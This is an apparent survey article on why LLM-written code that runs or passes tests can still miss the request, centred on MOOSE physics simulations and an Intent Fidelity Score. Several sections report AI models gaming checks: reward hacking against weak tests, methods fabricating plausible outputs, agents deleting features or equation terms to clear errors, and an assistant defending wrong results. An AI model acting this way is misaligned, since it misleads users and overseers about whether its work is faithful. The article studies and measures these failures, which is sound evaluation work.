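# Executability as a proxy for semantic fidelity in LLM code generation, and how execution checks are gamed

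## What an execution check establishes and what it leaves open

People and systems that receive code from a large language model (LLM) usually judge it by a mechanical check, such as whether the program compiles, starts, reaches a solution or passes its tests. This check is a proxy for whether the program does what the user asked. A program can pass it and still leave out part of the request.

One of the Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published for testing such models asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. Suppose a model answers:

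```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)
```

The function runs without error on any list of integers. For the list 5, 8, 7 it returns 12, which is correct. But the code omits the requested condition about positions, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 it returns 13 instead of 12.

### Running and being faithful

Executability means that code compiles, loads or runs without a reported error. Semantic fidelity means that what the code encodes matches what the user's request specified. Code can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

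| | Faithful to the request | Not faithful to the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs** | Working code | Silent failure |
| **Does not run** | Right content behind a mechanical fault, such as a missing import | Visible failure |

The cases in the bottom row are a nuisance, but an error message makes them visible. The top right cell is the more serious problem because it contains silent failures, where code passes its acceptance check (the mechanical test that determines whether generated code counts as a success) but is not faithful to the request.

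Much of the code that passes an execution check can still do the wrong thing. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write input files for MOOSE, an open-source physics simulator, on 220 problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a repair procedure driven by error messages, 83.2% of the files passed the execution check. Only 43.2% both passed and scored at least 0.85 out of 1 for agreement with the intended physics, while 40.0% passed but scored below 0.85. The execution rate alone would not have shown that nearly half of the files that ran fell short of that threshold.

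Fidelity is harder to measure than executability because it first requires a usable account of what the request contains. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) start with existing smart contracts, which are programs that move funds on a blockchain. A model describes a contract, another system rebuilds it from the description, and the researchers count the replayed transactions on which the copy behaves like the original. They also found that scoring only the functions that all the competing systems produced hides omissions, because a function that any system left out is excluded from the score.

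*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent that omits unstated requirements and silently rejected alternatives. Semantic fidelity, as defined here, covers only what the request specified, so a program can meet that standard and still not do what the user wanted.

### The ladder of acceptance checks

Acceptance checks differ a good deal in strength. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

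| Acceptance check | What a pass certifies | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text obeys the grammar of the language | Whether the names in it refer to anything |
| Compile | Names resolve and, in typed languages, types agree | What the program does when it runs |
| Run | No reported error on the path this run took | Other inputs, and whether the output is right |
| Solver status | An optimizer or simulator solved the problem as encoded | Whether the encoded problem is the requested one |
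| Tests | Outputs match expected values on chosen inputs | Other inputs, and requirements that no test exercises |
| Formal proof | The formal statement holds, for every input it covers | Whether that statement means what the request meant |

In the table's rows down to solver status, the check does not use the user's request. A compiler checks the program against the rules of a language, and a solver works on whatever equations or constraints it receives, so better compilers and solvers would not recover a condition in the request that the code omits. Only tests or a formal specification can check the program against the request, and they cover only the parts that somebody wrote into them.

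How much a successful compile shows about the code also depends on the language. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, asked six LLMs to write mocks, which are stand-ins for components such as databases and payment services that let a test run without the real thing. On average, 97% of the Python suites passed the compile check but only 78% of the Java ones did, partly because the Java check is stricter and requires correct types, imports and method signatures.

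Tests are the most used check, and their strength varies the most. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show a function by the model Code Llama 7B that should sort a string of number words. It passes the exercise's original tests but drops repeated words, so "three one three" would come back as "one three". More tests help, but slowly. For programs by a small model on competition problems, *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) measured a false-positive rate of 86.3% with one test and 60.1% with ten, where a false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept.

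Professional test suites have the same weakness. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (Krafczyk and Schmid, 2026) examined Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs in Java projects, each with the tests that expose it. For 59 of the bugs, deleting a single statement makes every test pass, although the human fix did more than delete code.

Proof checkers rank highest because they cover cases that no finite list of tests can. Stroebl and colleagues class them as oracle verifiers, which have no false positives, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) likewise contrasts them with unit tests, which treat a program as a black box. But a proof checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, so whether that statement matches the user's words has to be checked separately, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) does. It counts an output in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics,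 as faithful only if the output compiles and two LLM judges (language models that grade whether an output matches the request) each score its meaning at least 9 out of 10.

### Why running the code replaced comparing the text

Before execution became the norm, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes comparisons of tokens, syntax trees and whole programs. One common score, BLEU, came from machine translation and counts the short sequences that two texts share.

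The main objection, which Chen and colleagues gave in 2021, is that many programs that look nothing alike do the same thing, and a matching score penalizes all but one of them. An equally serious problem is that a wrong program can closely match the reference. The reference solution to the exercise above tests both the position and the oddness of each element, and deleting the few characters that test the position makes the program wrong but leaves nearly all of the text intact. When Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect solutions to individual problems, the two distributions overlapped heavily.

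Their replacement was HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counts as correct if it passes all its tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. For several attempts they reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. They draw n samples for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

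pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains only failures. With five samples, two of which pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. Plugging the raw success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² would give 0.64, an instance of the bias that made the authors avoid it.

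Running generated code against tests became the standard way to evaluate it. By late 2025, the best success rates on HumanEval were above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses pass@1 as its primary metric and keeps CodeBLEU, a similarity score that also compares syntax and data flow, only as a smooth signal during training. However, the AlphaCode work had found early on that inadequate tests commonly marked incorrect programs as correct.

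Execution checks are still useful. They take little effort compared with expert review, and they can be repeated on every version of a program, within limits. Krafczyk and Schmid, who strictly required reproducible test behaviour, judged 180 of the Defects4J bugs unfit for repair experiments. Execution checks also help models remove real errors. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that undefined references fell by 86.8% and syntax errors by 75.5% when models had access to a compiler.

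Passing is also usually necessary for success, since a program that does not start is of little use. The exceptions arise when the check itself is faulty. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's verifier, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 admitted bad work. The benchmark's builders had first blamed the model in all but one case.

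Execution checks catch a minority of the failures in larger programs. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026), where models wrote whole applications, failures to build, import or load for testing made up about 15% to 20% of all failures, and the rest occurred after the program could run.

### How a check becomes a target

An execution check is a measurement when it is applied once to code written without regard to it. If the result influences which code gets written or kept, the check becomes a proxy metric that the system optimizes in place of semantic fidelity.

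The mildest pressure comes from a repair loop, which returns error messages or other feedback to the model and asks for corrected code until a check passes. Coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands over many steps, do this routinely. In the mocking study by Ning and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro passed 44% of the Java tests on its own and between 71% and 89% inside three different agents. Higher pass rates did not consistently bring higher fidelity. On the Python tasks, the agent mini-SWE-agent and the model GPT-5.5 without an agent both passed about 96% of test cases, but their scripted responses differed considerably, scoring 49 and 72 out of 100 respectively for how well they matched the reference responses. The underlying models differ, so the agent alone may not explain the gap, and matching against a single reference can penalize a legitimate alternative.

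Choosing among many candidates puts more optimization pressure on an execution check. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when they drew 100 samples per problem and kept one that passed the tests. The same tests were used to select and score the samples, so the second figure is the share of problems for which at least one sample passed those tests. It doesn't measure whether the selected programs would pass other tests.

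Unlike repair and selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. For code, the reward often comes from test results.

The known hazard is reward hacking, or scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the objective it stands for. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures this for code by training a model against one set of tests and keeping a better "gold" set out of training. A solution is a hack if its score on the training tests is above one threshold and its gold score is below another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two overlapping sources of reward hacking. The reward may be flawed, for example because the tests check too little, and better tests address this. The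 environment may also be too loose, for example because an agent can alter the tests, and this needs tighter restrictions.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also cites a proof that a proxy reward is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The proof addresses whether exploits exist. How often training finds them has to be measured, and it varies a lot by domain.

### Omission and exploit

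Silent failures are either omissions or exploits. In an omission, the code leaves out or changes requested content, but nothing suggests that it was written to target the check. In an exploit, the code is written to pass the check instead of doing the task.

Sometimes the code itself is enough to tell. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, had three inexpensive models write Java methods for 992 mathematical puzzles and forbade hard-coded answers. All 7,593 resulting methods had the required signature, but 38.4% did not compute the value they returned. In one condition, 792 methods relied on a routine that scrambled the puzzle's number into a plausible integer without using the puzzle's text. It answered all 792 requests, never correctly. Nobody could mistake that routine for a failed attempt at the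 mathematics. Methods that did attempt the computation answered less reliably, since some crashed or ran out of time, yet 19.3% of their answers were right. A check for "returns a number" would have preferred the fabrications. (The authors generated each condition only once, and the results say nothing about stronger models.)

More often, a reader can't tell from the code alone whether it exploits the check or contains a mistake. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) examined jKali, a repair tool that removes code until the tests pass. Its patches were correct for 2 of 52 builds. One incorrect patch deleted the line that attached headers to a web request, and passed because the test checked only the status code of the reply. jKali made this deletion because it searches for whatever satisfies the tests. A language model could make the same deletion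 because it wrongly judged the line redundant. The resulting file would be identical to jKali's, even though the model had made a mistake rather than exploited the test.

Telling them apart requires evidence about how the model produced the code. The gold-test study just described checks whether a model rates its own solution as correct, whether it predicts what the training tests will accept, and whether it can identify a way to exploit the difference. A solution is much more likely to be an exploit if the model rates it as wrong, predicts that it will pass and submits it anyway than if the model rates it as correct.

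*Incident-Arena* (2026) gives agents repair tasks and examines records of their behaviour. An LLM judge assigns each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes unsuccessfully probing for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, such as deliberately producing a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix. Exploits that also earn the reward form a separate tier. The thresholds are conventions and the judge can err, so exploit counts are best read as estimates.

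### Why retrying does not raise fidelity

We can calculate exactly, for a simple case, the effect of retrying until a check passes. The example below uses invented numbers.

Let each attempt produce faithful, running code with probability a, and unfaithful, running code with probability b. Otherwise it does not run, and the system tries again, up to n times. Attempts are independent. All n fail with probability (1 − a − b)ⁿ, so the system ends with accepted code with probability

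1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows. Now consider the attempt that ends the process. Whether it is the first or the fiftieth, it is a running attempt, and a running attempt is faithful with probability

a / (a + b).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. With a = b = 0.2, one attempt produces accepted code for 40% of tasks and five attempts for 92%, but half of the accepted programs are unfaithful in either case. Silent failures therefore rise from 20% to 46% of all tasks. If a silent failure does twice as much harm as a faithful program does good, each extra attempt does more harm than good on average.

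Iyengar (2026) proves a more general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for systems that pick at random among accepted candidates. For a single model, it reduces to the same ceiling on success, a / (a + b).

Retrying works less well on real tasks than this suggests, because they differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass early, and the tasks still being retried after several failures are those on which false positives are more likely. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of HumanEval tasks are easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves them correctly 87% of the time, and that it solves the rest 13% of the time. They also estimated that the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. With these values, the formulas above imply that 84% of the programs accepted on a first attempt are correct. If the system retries every task until something passes, the share falls to about 72%. Differences in difficulty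 also mean that retrying increases coverage less than the average solve rate suggests. Iyengar notes that a model which solves the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time would solve 96% of the problems at least once in ten tries if all were equally hard, but the measured solve rates give 61%.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. In a repair loop, the model receives the error message and edits the offending code. Deleting that code may be the easiest way to make the program run, and Song and colleagues describe this as a common repair in physics simulations. Suppose the first attempt has a = b = 0.2 as before, but each repair produces faithful running code with probability 0.1 and unfaithful running code with probability 0.3. The pass rate over five attempts is still 92%, so it doesn't reveal that the faithful share of accepted programs has dropped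 from 50% to 36%.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how strong this tendency can be. Wynter planted rule violations in new features of open-source projects and asked agents to fix them. Without an external checker, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the feature instead of fixing the violation in 44 of 125 runs. It had received no violation report, so deletion can happen without a visible check. Given reports from an external checker, the same model removed the feature in 17 runs, and in none once the checker also flagged deleted files. For the medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the reports alone barely helped (31 removals before, 29 after), while flagging deletions cut the number to 2. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason to want a replication, but the scoring did not use the checker.

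## Physics simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

Engineers use physics simulators to predict how heat, fluids and stresses behave where experiments are expensive or dangerous, such as in a reactor core. The user writes an input file that describes the physics, and the simulator solves the equations in that file. Several research groups have built systems in which a language model writes the file. Song and colleagues looked at four of these systems and found that all of them treated a successful run as a sign of a correct file.

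Some groups require slightly more than code that runs. In *Re4*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2025) had one model review solver programs written by another, which raised DeepSeek R1's success rate from 59% to 82%. They counted a program as successful if it had no bugs and its output contained no NaN values, which mark calculations with no valid result. A program that solves a different equation can meet that standard, and they measured the accuracy of the solutions separately.

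MOOSE, the simulator Song and colleagues studied, allows a stricter check because an ordinary program can recover the equation from the input file.

### How an input file encodes an equation

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. Darcy's pressure equation, which describes slow flow through porous rock, is a simple one:

−∇ · ((K/μ) ∇p) = 0

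Here p is the fluid's pressure, K is the rock's permeability and μ is the fluid's viscosity. The gradient ∇p gives the direction and steepness of the rise in pressure. Fluid flows from high pressure to low, and the equation requires that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

The equation determines the pressure only if the user also supplies boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the rock. If the pressure changes over time, the user has to supply an initial condition as well.

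MOOSE does not solve the equation in this form. It multiplies the equation by a test function ψ, integrates over the whole region, and looks for a pressure that makes the result zero for every test function in a chosen set. After integration by parts, this gives the weak form:

∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ) ∇p dΩ − ∫ ψ (K/μ) ∇p · n dΓ = 0

The integral over Ω covers the interior and the integral over Γ covers the boundary, where n points outward. What matters here is that the weak form is a sum, and that the input file builds the sum from separate objects. MOOSE calls an object that adds an interior term a Kernel. The Darcy example needs only four entries:

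| Entry in the input file | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| `DarcyFluxPressure`, a Kernel acting on the pressure | The interior integral |
| `DirichletBC` on the left boundary | A fixed pressure of 1,000,000 |
| `DirichletBC` on the right boundary | A fixed pressure of 0 |
| A material block | K = 10⁻¹² and μ = 10⁻³ |

MOOSE includes a term in the equation only if the input file contains the object for that term. When an object is missing, the remaining terms still form an equation, and MOOSE can often solve it. Similarly, if the file has no boundary condition for an edge, the boundary integral there is zero, so no fluid crosses the edge, and MOOSE gives no error message.

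Song and colleagues give several examples of incorrect simulations that converged without reporting a problem and produced plausible plots. In one, a model left out the time-derivative term when simulating the changing temperature of a steel rod, so the simulation jumped to its final state in a single step. Another held one side of an object at the temperature of the surrounding air instead of applying the requested convective cooling, and the temperature near that side was off by about 80 K. A third used a thermal conductivity of 0.3 where the user had specified 3.

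### What error-driven repair removes

Suppose that a file for a heated rod contains a `TimeDerivative` object that refers to a heat capacity, and that the file never defines the heat capacity. MOOSE stops and reports the undefined property. The model can clear the error by supplying the value, or it can delete the object that needed it. Deletion turns the equation

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇ · (k ∇T) = 0

into

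−∇ · (k ∇T) = 0,

where T is temperature, ρ is density, c is heat capacity and k is conductivity. The error disappears. MOOSE now computes the temperature that the rod would eventually reach, and the user, who wanted to know how fast it warms up, gets no answer to that question.

Song and colleagues document worse cases. In an elasticity problem, the first draft contained the right stress terms but referred to an undefined stiffness. The repairing model removed the stress terms, which left a file that MOOSE could parse but that contained no physics. In another problem, a small mismatch in a material property led the model to restructure the whole file, and in doing so it dropped two of the three boundary conditions and changed the treatment of time.

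*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) reports the same problem with GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock deformation. During development, the paper's system regenerated an input file to remove warnings about scheduled events, and the new file lacked the event that drove the solver. GEOS exited without taking any time steps. When the system repairs a user's file, it now permits only local edits to a copy, and before the next run a program checks that the parts that already worked are still there.

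Deletion is probably not the main reason that repaired files are unfaithful, however. Song and colleagues do not count how often it happens, but widespread deletion should have lowered their average fidelity scores, and the averages did not fall. Files from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 with no repair and 0.753 after execution repair. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.756 and 0.757. These averages could hide some deletions, because a file that cannot be parsed scores 0 and fixing it raises the average. Still, it seems more common that the first draft already had the wrong physics and that repair made it run without correcting the physics.

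A test with DeepSeek V4 Flash supports this reading. With access to MOOSE's documentation, 41.8% of the model's files passed the execution check. Adding a round of execution repair and a helper program that fills in missing settings raised this to 74.1%. The share of files that passed and were faithful rose by only 10.4 percentage points, from 25.5% to 35.9%, while the share that passed but were unfaithful rose by 21.8 points, from 16.4% to 38.2%. These silent failures were about two thirds of the net gain in running files.

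The researchers also made execution the explicit goal. They gave DeepSeek 20 problems that couple several kinds of physics and told it to write a minimal running substitute whenever the full problem was difficult. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. One problem was to model carbon diffusing into a two-dimensional steel part as its temperature changed. The substitute modelled temperature in one dimension and left out the carbon. Because the model had permission to simplify, this is little evidence of what it would do unprompted, but it shows how much physics a file can lose while becoming easier to run.

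### Reconstructing the equation and scoring it

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose is semantic reconstruction, which means recovering from the finished code a description of what it encodes and comparing that with the request. For MOOSE, the recovery step needs no language model. (Systems for checking optimization models often give this job to a language model, whose own misreadings then become a source of error.) It relies on a table that assigns each type of Kernel to a kind of mathematical term. The program works as follows:

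1. It parses the file and reads from the solver settings whether the simulation is transient (changing over time) or steady.
2. It looks up each Kernel in the table and records the variable, the kind of term and the coefficient.
3. If the table does not contain a Kernel, the program puts it on a list of unresolved objects, which do not count towards the score.
4. It records the type, location and value of each boundary condition, and does much the same for initial conditions and materials.

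The output has six parts: the terms of the equation, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the coefficients and material properties, the time scheme, and the domain. A contract, which is a structured list of what the code must contain, has the same format, so comparing a file with its contract is mechanical. The table covers 762 of the 766 Kernel terms in the benchmark's reference files.

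The Intent Fidelity Score (IFS) summarizes the comparison. Each item in the reference contract becomes a checkpoint with a weight, and

IFS = 1 − (total weight of failed checkpoints) / (total weight of all checkpoints).

Experts chose the penalty weight for each type of error. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4 because it changes the class of the equation. The weight is 3 for a wrong dominant term, 2 for a missing coupling between variables or the wrong type of boundary or initial condition, 1 for a wrong value, and 0.7 for a missing source term. A coefficient passes if it is within 10% of the reference.

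Here is an invented example. A user asks how the temperature of a metal rod changes over 60 seconds. The rod starts at 20 degrees and has a conductivity of 3. An internal heater warms it, the left end stays at 100 degrees, and air at 20 degrees cools the right end by convection. After a repair loop, the model returns this file (without the mesh and variable definitions):

```
[Kernels]
  [conduction]
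    type = HeatConduction
    variable = T
  []
  [heater]
    type = HeatSource
    variable = T
    value = 500
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [hot_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
    boundary = left
    value = 100
  []
  [cool_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
    boundary = right
    value = 20
  []
[]
[ICs]
  [start]
    type = ConstantIC
    variable = T
    value = 20
  []
[]
[Materials]
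  [metal]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = 'thermal_conductivity'
    prop_values = '3'
  []
[]
[Executioner]
  type = Transient
  dt = 1
  end_time = 60
[]
```

The example below simplifies the scoring to one checkpoint per item and assumes a weight of 4 for the time scheme, which the published scale does not list separately.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time derivative of T | 4 | Fails: no such Kernel |
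| Heat conduction | 3 | Passes |
| Internal heat source | 0.7 | Passes |
| Fixed temperature on the left | 2 | Passes |
| Convective cooling on the right | 2 | Fails: fixed temperature |
| Initial temperature | 2 | Passes |
| Conductivity | 1 | Passes |
| Transient time scheme | 4 | Passes |

The checkpoint weights add up to 18.7 and those of the failed checkpoints to 6, so the IFS is 1 − 6/18.7, or about 0.68. The time-scheme checkpoint passes because the solver settings still contain the word `Transient`, even though the equation no longer depends on time.

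Suppose a second file gets both of those items right but leaves out the heater and sets the conductivity to 0.3, a tenth of the correct value. Its failures add up to 1.7, and it scores 0.91. That is above the 0.85 threshold, so the file would count as faithful. The score is much better at detecting a change in the kind of equation than at detecting an error that matters to the user.

### MooseBench and the controlled audit

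Song and colleagues' 220 problems form a benchmark called MooseBench. Of these, 102 involve heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous media, elasticity, plasticity and phase-field models, which describe how regions of different material form and move. Each request describes the physics without naming MOOSE objects and gives every value the simulation needs. The hardest problem follows three chemicals that turn into one another along a tube, and its equation has ten terms. Each request comes with an input file written by an expert, which the reconstruction program turns into the reference contract. Reviewers checked the request, the file and the contract against each other.

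The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the simplest condition, a model wrote the file directly from the request. In another, it first wrote its own contract and then used it as a checklist. A further condition also allowed up to two rounds of refinement, in which the model received a list of differences between its contract and its file, such as a missing term or the wrong type of boundary condition.

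| Model | Mean IFS, direct | With a contract | With contract and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.782 |

These averages do not show which files ran. To show that, the researchers compared execution repair with equation-level feedback, using the same helper program for missing settings in both. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

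| Model | Feedback | Runs | Runs and is faithful | Faithful share of files that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution | 83.2% | 43.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation | 91.4% | 60.0% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution | 82.3% | 42.3% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation | 86.8% | 56.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution | 74.1% | 35.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation | 87.7% | 60.0% | 68% |

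After execution repair, the running files from the other two models also split roughly evenly between faithful and unfaithful, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, equation-level feedback produced 37 more faithful running files out of 220 and 19 fewer unfaithful ones.

Feedback about equations also made more files run. The researchers' explanation is that files written from a contract refer to their variables and materials more consistently, which leaves the helper program fewer gaps to fill. Error logs, by contrast, usually show only the first failure, so fixing it may expose the next one. The effect was largest for GPT-4.1-mini, a weak model, whose share of running files rose from 25.5% to 63.2%.

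### How far to trust the audit

The audit counts a file as running if MOOSE exits normally, if the solver starts before the first error appears, or if two seconds pass without an error. A simulation that starts but later fails to converge can therefore pass. The share of files that both converge and are faithful may be lower than the table suggests, for both kinds of feedback.

The two methods also differ in their starting point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback. Execution repair starts from a file that the model wrote directly, while the equation-level method starts from a contract. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the earlier results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the contract, which added 0.056 to the mean IFS, against 0.016 for refinement. For DeepSeek, refinement added more than the contract (0.114 against 0.069). Developers might get a good part of the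 improvement just by asking the model to write down the physics first, at least with the stronger models.

A more basic concern is that IFS both guides the repair and grades the result. As a precaution, the system compares the file during repair with the contract that the model extracted from the request, and has no access to the reference contract used for grading. It therefore cannot copy the answers, and if the model misreads the request, repair moves the file towards the misreading and lowers the final grade. But both comparisons use the same table and weights, and the system keeps a revision only if the score goes up. Neither repair nor grading will catch an error that the table cannot express.

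The score breakdown gives some reason for concern, because the total improved while the coefficient score, which has little weight in the total, got worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the term score rose from 0.742 with execution repair to 0.924 with equation-level feedback, and the boundary condition score rose from 0.767 to 0.828, but the coefficient score fell from 0.745 to 0.633. The coefficient score also fell for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Refinement doesn't appear to be the cause. In the runs without the helper program, the contract step alone lowered Claude's coefficient score from 0.737 to 0.435, and refinement raised it to 0.485. Part of the drop may be a measurement artefact, since in one documented case the checker failed a coefficient because it had read the value as text instead of a number.

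The researchers compared IFS with simulation results for 30 pairs of input files, each made up of a correct file and one with a deliberate error in a term, a boundary value or a coefficient. They ran both files and measured the difference between the final solutions, relative to the size of the correct one. All the simulations converged, so an execution check would have caught none of the errors. IFS dropped clearly when the structure of the equation was wrong, but it could stay near 1 when only a coefficient was wrong, even though the solution had changed considerably.

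Even a comparison of solutions can miss a wrong coefficient. In the Darcy example, the permeability is the same everywhere and the file fixes the pressure at both ends, so the pressure falls in a straight line from left to right whatever the permeability is. A tenfold error in permeability would leave the pressure plot unchanged but make the flow rate wrong by the same factor.

To measure errors of this kind, the researchers add a Material Consistency Score (MCS), the fraction of coefficients and material properties in the reference that the generated file matches. They could calculate it for 176 of the 220 files from one set of runs, and 32 of those had a high IFS but a low MCS. DeepSeek then repaired 22 such files using a list of the mismatches, which raised their average MCS from 0.316 to 0.985. The definition of the score implies that this list came from a comparison with the reference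 file. If so, the improvement is less impressive, because there is no reference file in ordinary use.

Of the 766 imperfect files that models had written directly, 12.5% had only coefficient or material errors. These files had an average IFS of 0.94, so most of them probably counted as faithful if they ran.

After equation-level repair, between 27.7% and 31.4% of all 220 cases still ran with an IFS below 0.85. More rounds of repair would probably not help much. In one DeepSeek run, the first round raised the average from 0.715 to 0.782 and the second only to 0.786. Better contracts may not be enough either, since DeepSeek's average rose only from 0.765 to 0.772 when GPT-5.4 wrote its contracts. The hard cases cluster in certain areas of physics. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average for phase-field problems barely improved (0.712 to 0.719), and the average for steady heat conduction fell from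 0.925 after execution repair to 0.891. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may leave fewer such cases.

### Other simulators and other designs

Reconstruction is easy in MOOSE because each object represents a piece of mathematics. Song and colleagues tried the same approach on four other languages for writing PDEs (UFL, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito), analysing the code without running it. On 27 problems in FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito, DeepSeek's mean IFS rose from 0.815 to 0.899. On 30 difficult UFL problems it rose from 0.580 to 0.749, and on 25 ordinary ones it stayed at 0.779. These trials are small, and the larger gains reported for "hard" cases need careful reading because a hard case is defined as one where the first attempt scored below 0.7, and such a case has more room to go up than down. OpenFOAM, a widely used simulator of fluid flow, does not expose the weak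 form directly and would need a different kind of contract.

Another approach is to keep the language model from writing the equations. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system that parses the user's request and then uses fixed code to generate the weak form. The model therefore cannot drop a term while writing the solver, but the system can still misread the request.

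Taverniers and colleagues tested this division of labour on two problems about storing carbon dioxide underground. Giving the model current documentation and worked examples raised the number of structurally valid input files from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20. But the simulations passed all the acceptance requirements in 20 of 20 attempts only when fixed rules prepared the entire input. The requirements test physical consistency and fidelity to the request separately. One physics check compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected. A simulation that injects at the wrong rate would pass this check because the two amounts would still agree, so another check compares the injection rate with the requested rate.

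These rules cover only the physics they were written for. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher with no MOOSE experience who used GPT and Claude assistants to simulate graphene growing from methane gas in a hot tube. Both assistants left the gas density out of the term for how the moving gas carries methane. The omission is harmless if the density is constant, but here it varied fourfold. The simulation converged and showed the methane falling to about 27% of its initial level, as it might if the graphene were using it up. The table behind IFS would probably not help with such an error, because it gives transport terms the same label with or without a density factor.

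The same project shows the risk of asking the assistant whether its result is right. One model of the surface chemistry lacked the factor that slows growth as the surface fills up, and this and related mistakes made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. The assistant defended the wrong results through three revisions with plausible-sounding physical arguments. A set of tests with answers known in advance did work. For instance, with the surface reaction switched off, the methane level should be the same along the whole tube, so any drop points to an error in the transport term. This is a single case study, but the test takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's impression of the plots.

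### Agents that check solvers by running them

Many solvers are ordinary Python programs with no table linking each line to a term in an equation, so someone has to read the code, run it, or both. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models do this. They collected 32 short solvers for heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a faulty copy of each by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling a step. All the faulty copies still ran. Varying the comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs.

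Two Gemini models first judged each program by reading it, then could take up to six actions, such as modifying and rerunning the solver or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. Running the code helped most where accuracy from reading alone was low. Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, while Gemini 3.7 Flash at its high reasoning setting gained 1.9 points from a starting accuracy of 93%.

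The weaker model was often right for the wrong reason. Even with reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 missed every actual defect in 31% of the faulty programs that it correctly rejected. In one example, it noticed that the output had turned into NaN values and blamed a calculation that was fine, while the real cause was a flipped sign elsewhere. A repair based on that diagnosis would change correct code. Gemini 3.7 found at least one genuine defect in every faulty program that it rejected. (Another model graded these explanations. A human expert who checked 20 of them agreed with its verdict on whether the agent had found a real defect in 19.)

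In a separate experiment, eight open-weight models compared a solver's code with its equations, a verbal description and its numerical output. They reported a disagreement in 63% of cases where the code was faulty, but also in 47% of cases where everything matched. This small difference is a reason to use mechanical comparison wherever a simulator allows it.

The agents' high accuracy probably overstates how well they would catch the failures in MOOSE files. Many of the planted defects made the solution blow up or oscillate, which anyone who runs the program can notice. The agents also had no user request to compare the program with. They judged whether it solved its own type of equation correctly, so a correct steady-state solver would pass even if the user had asked for a transient one.

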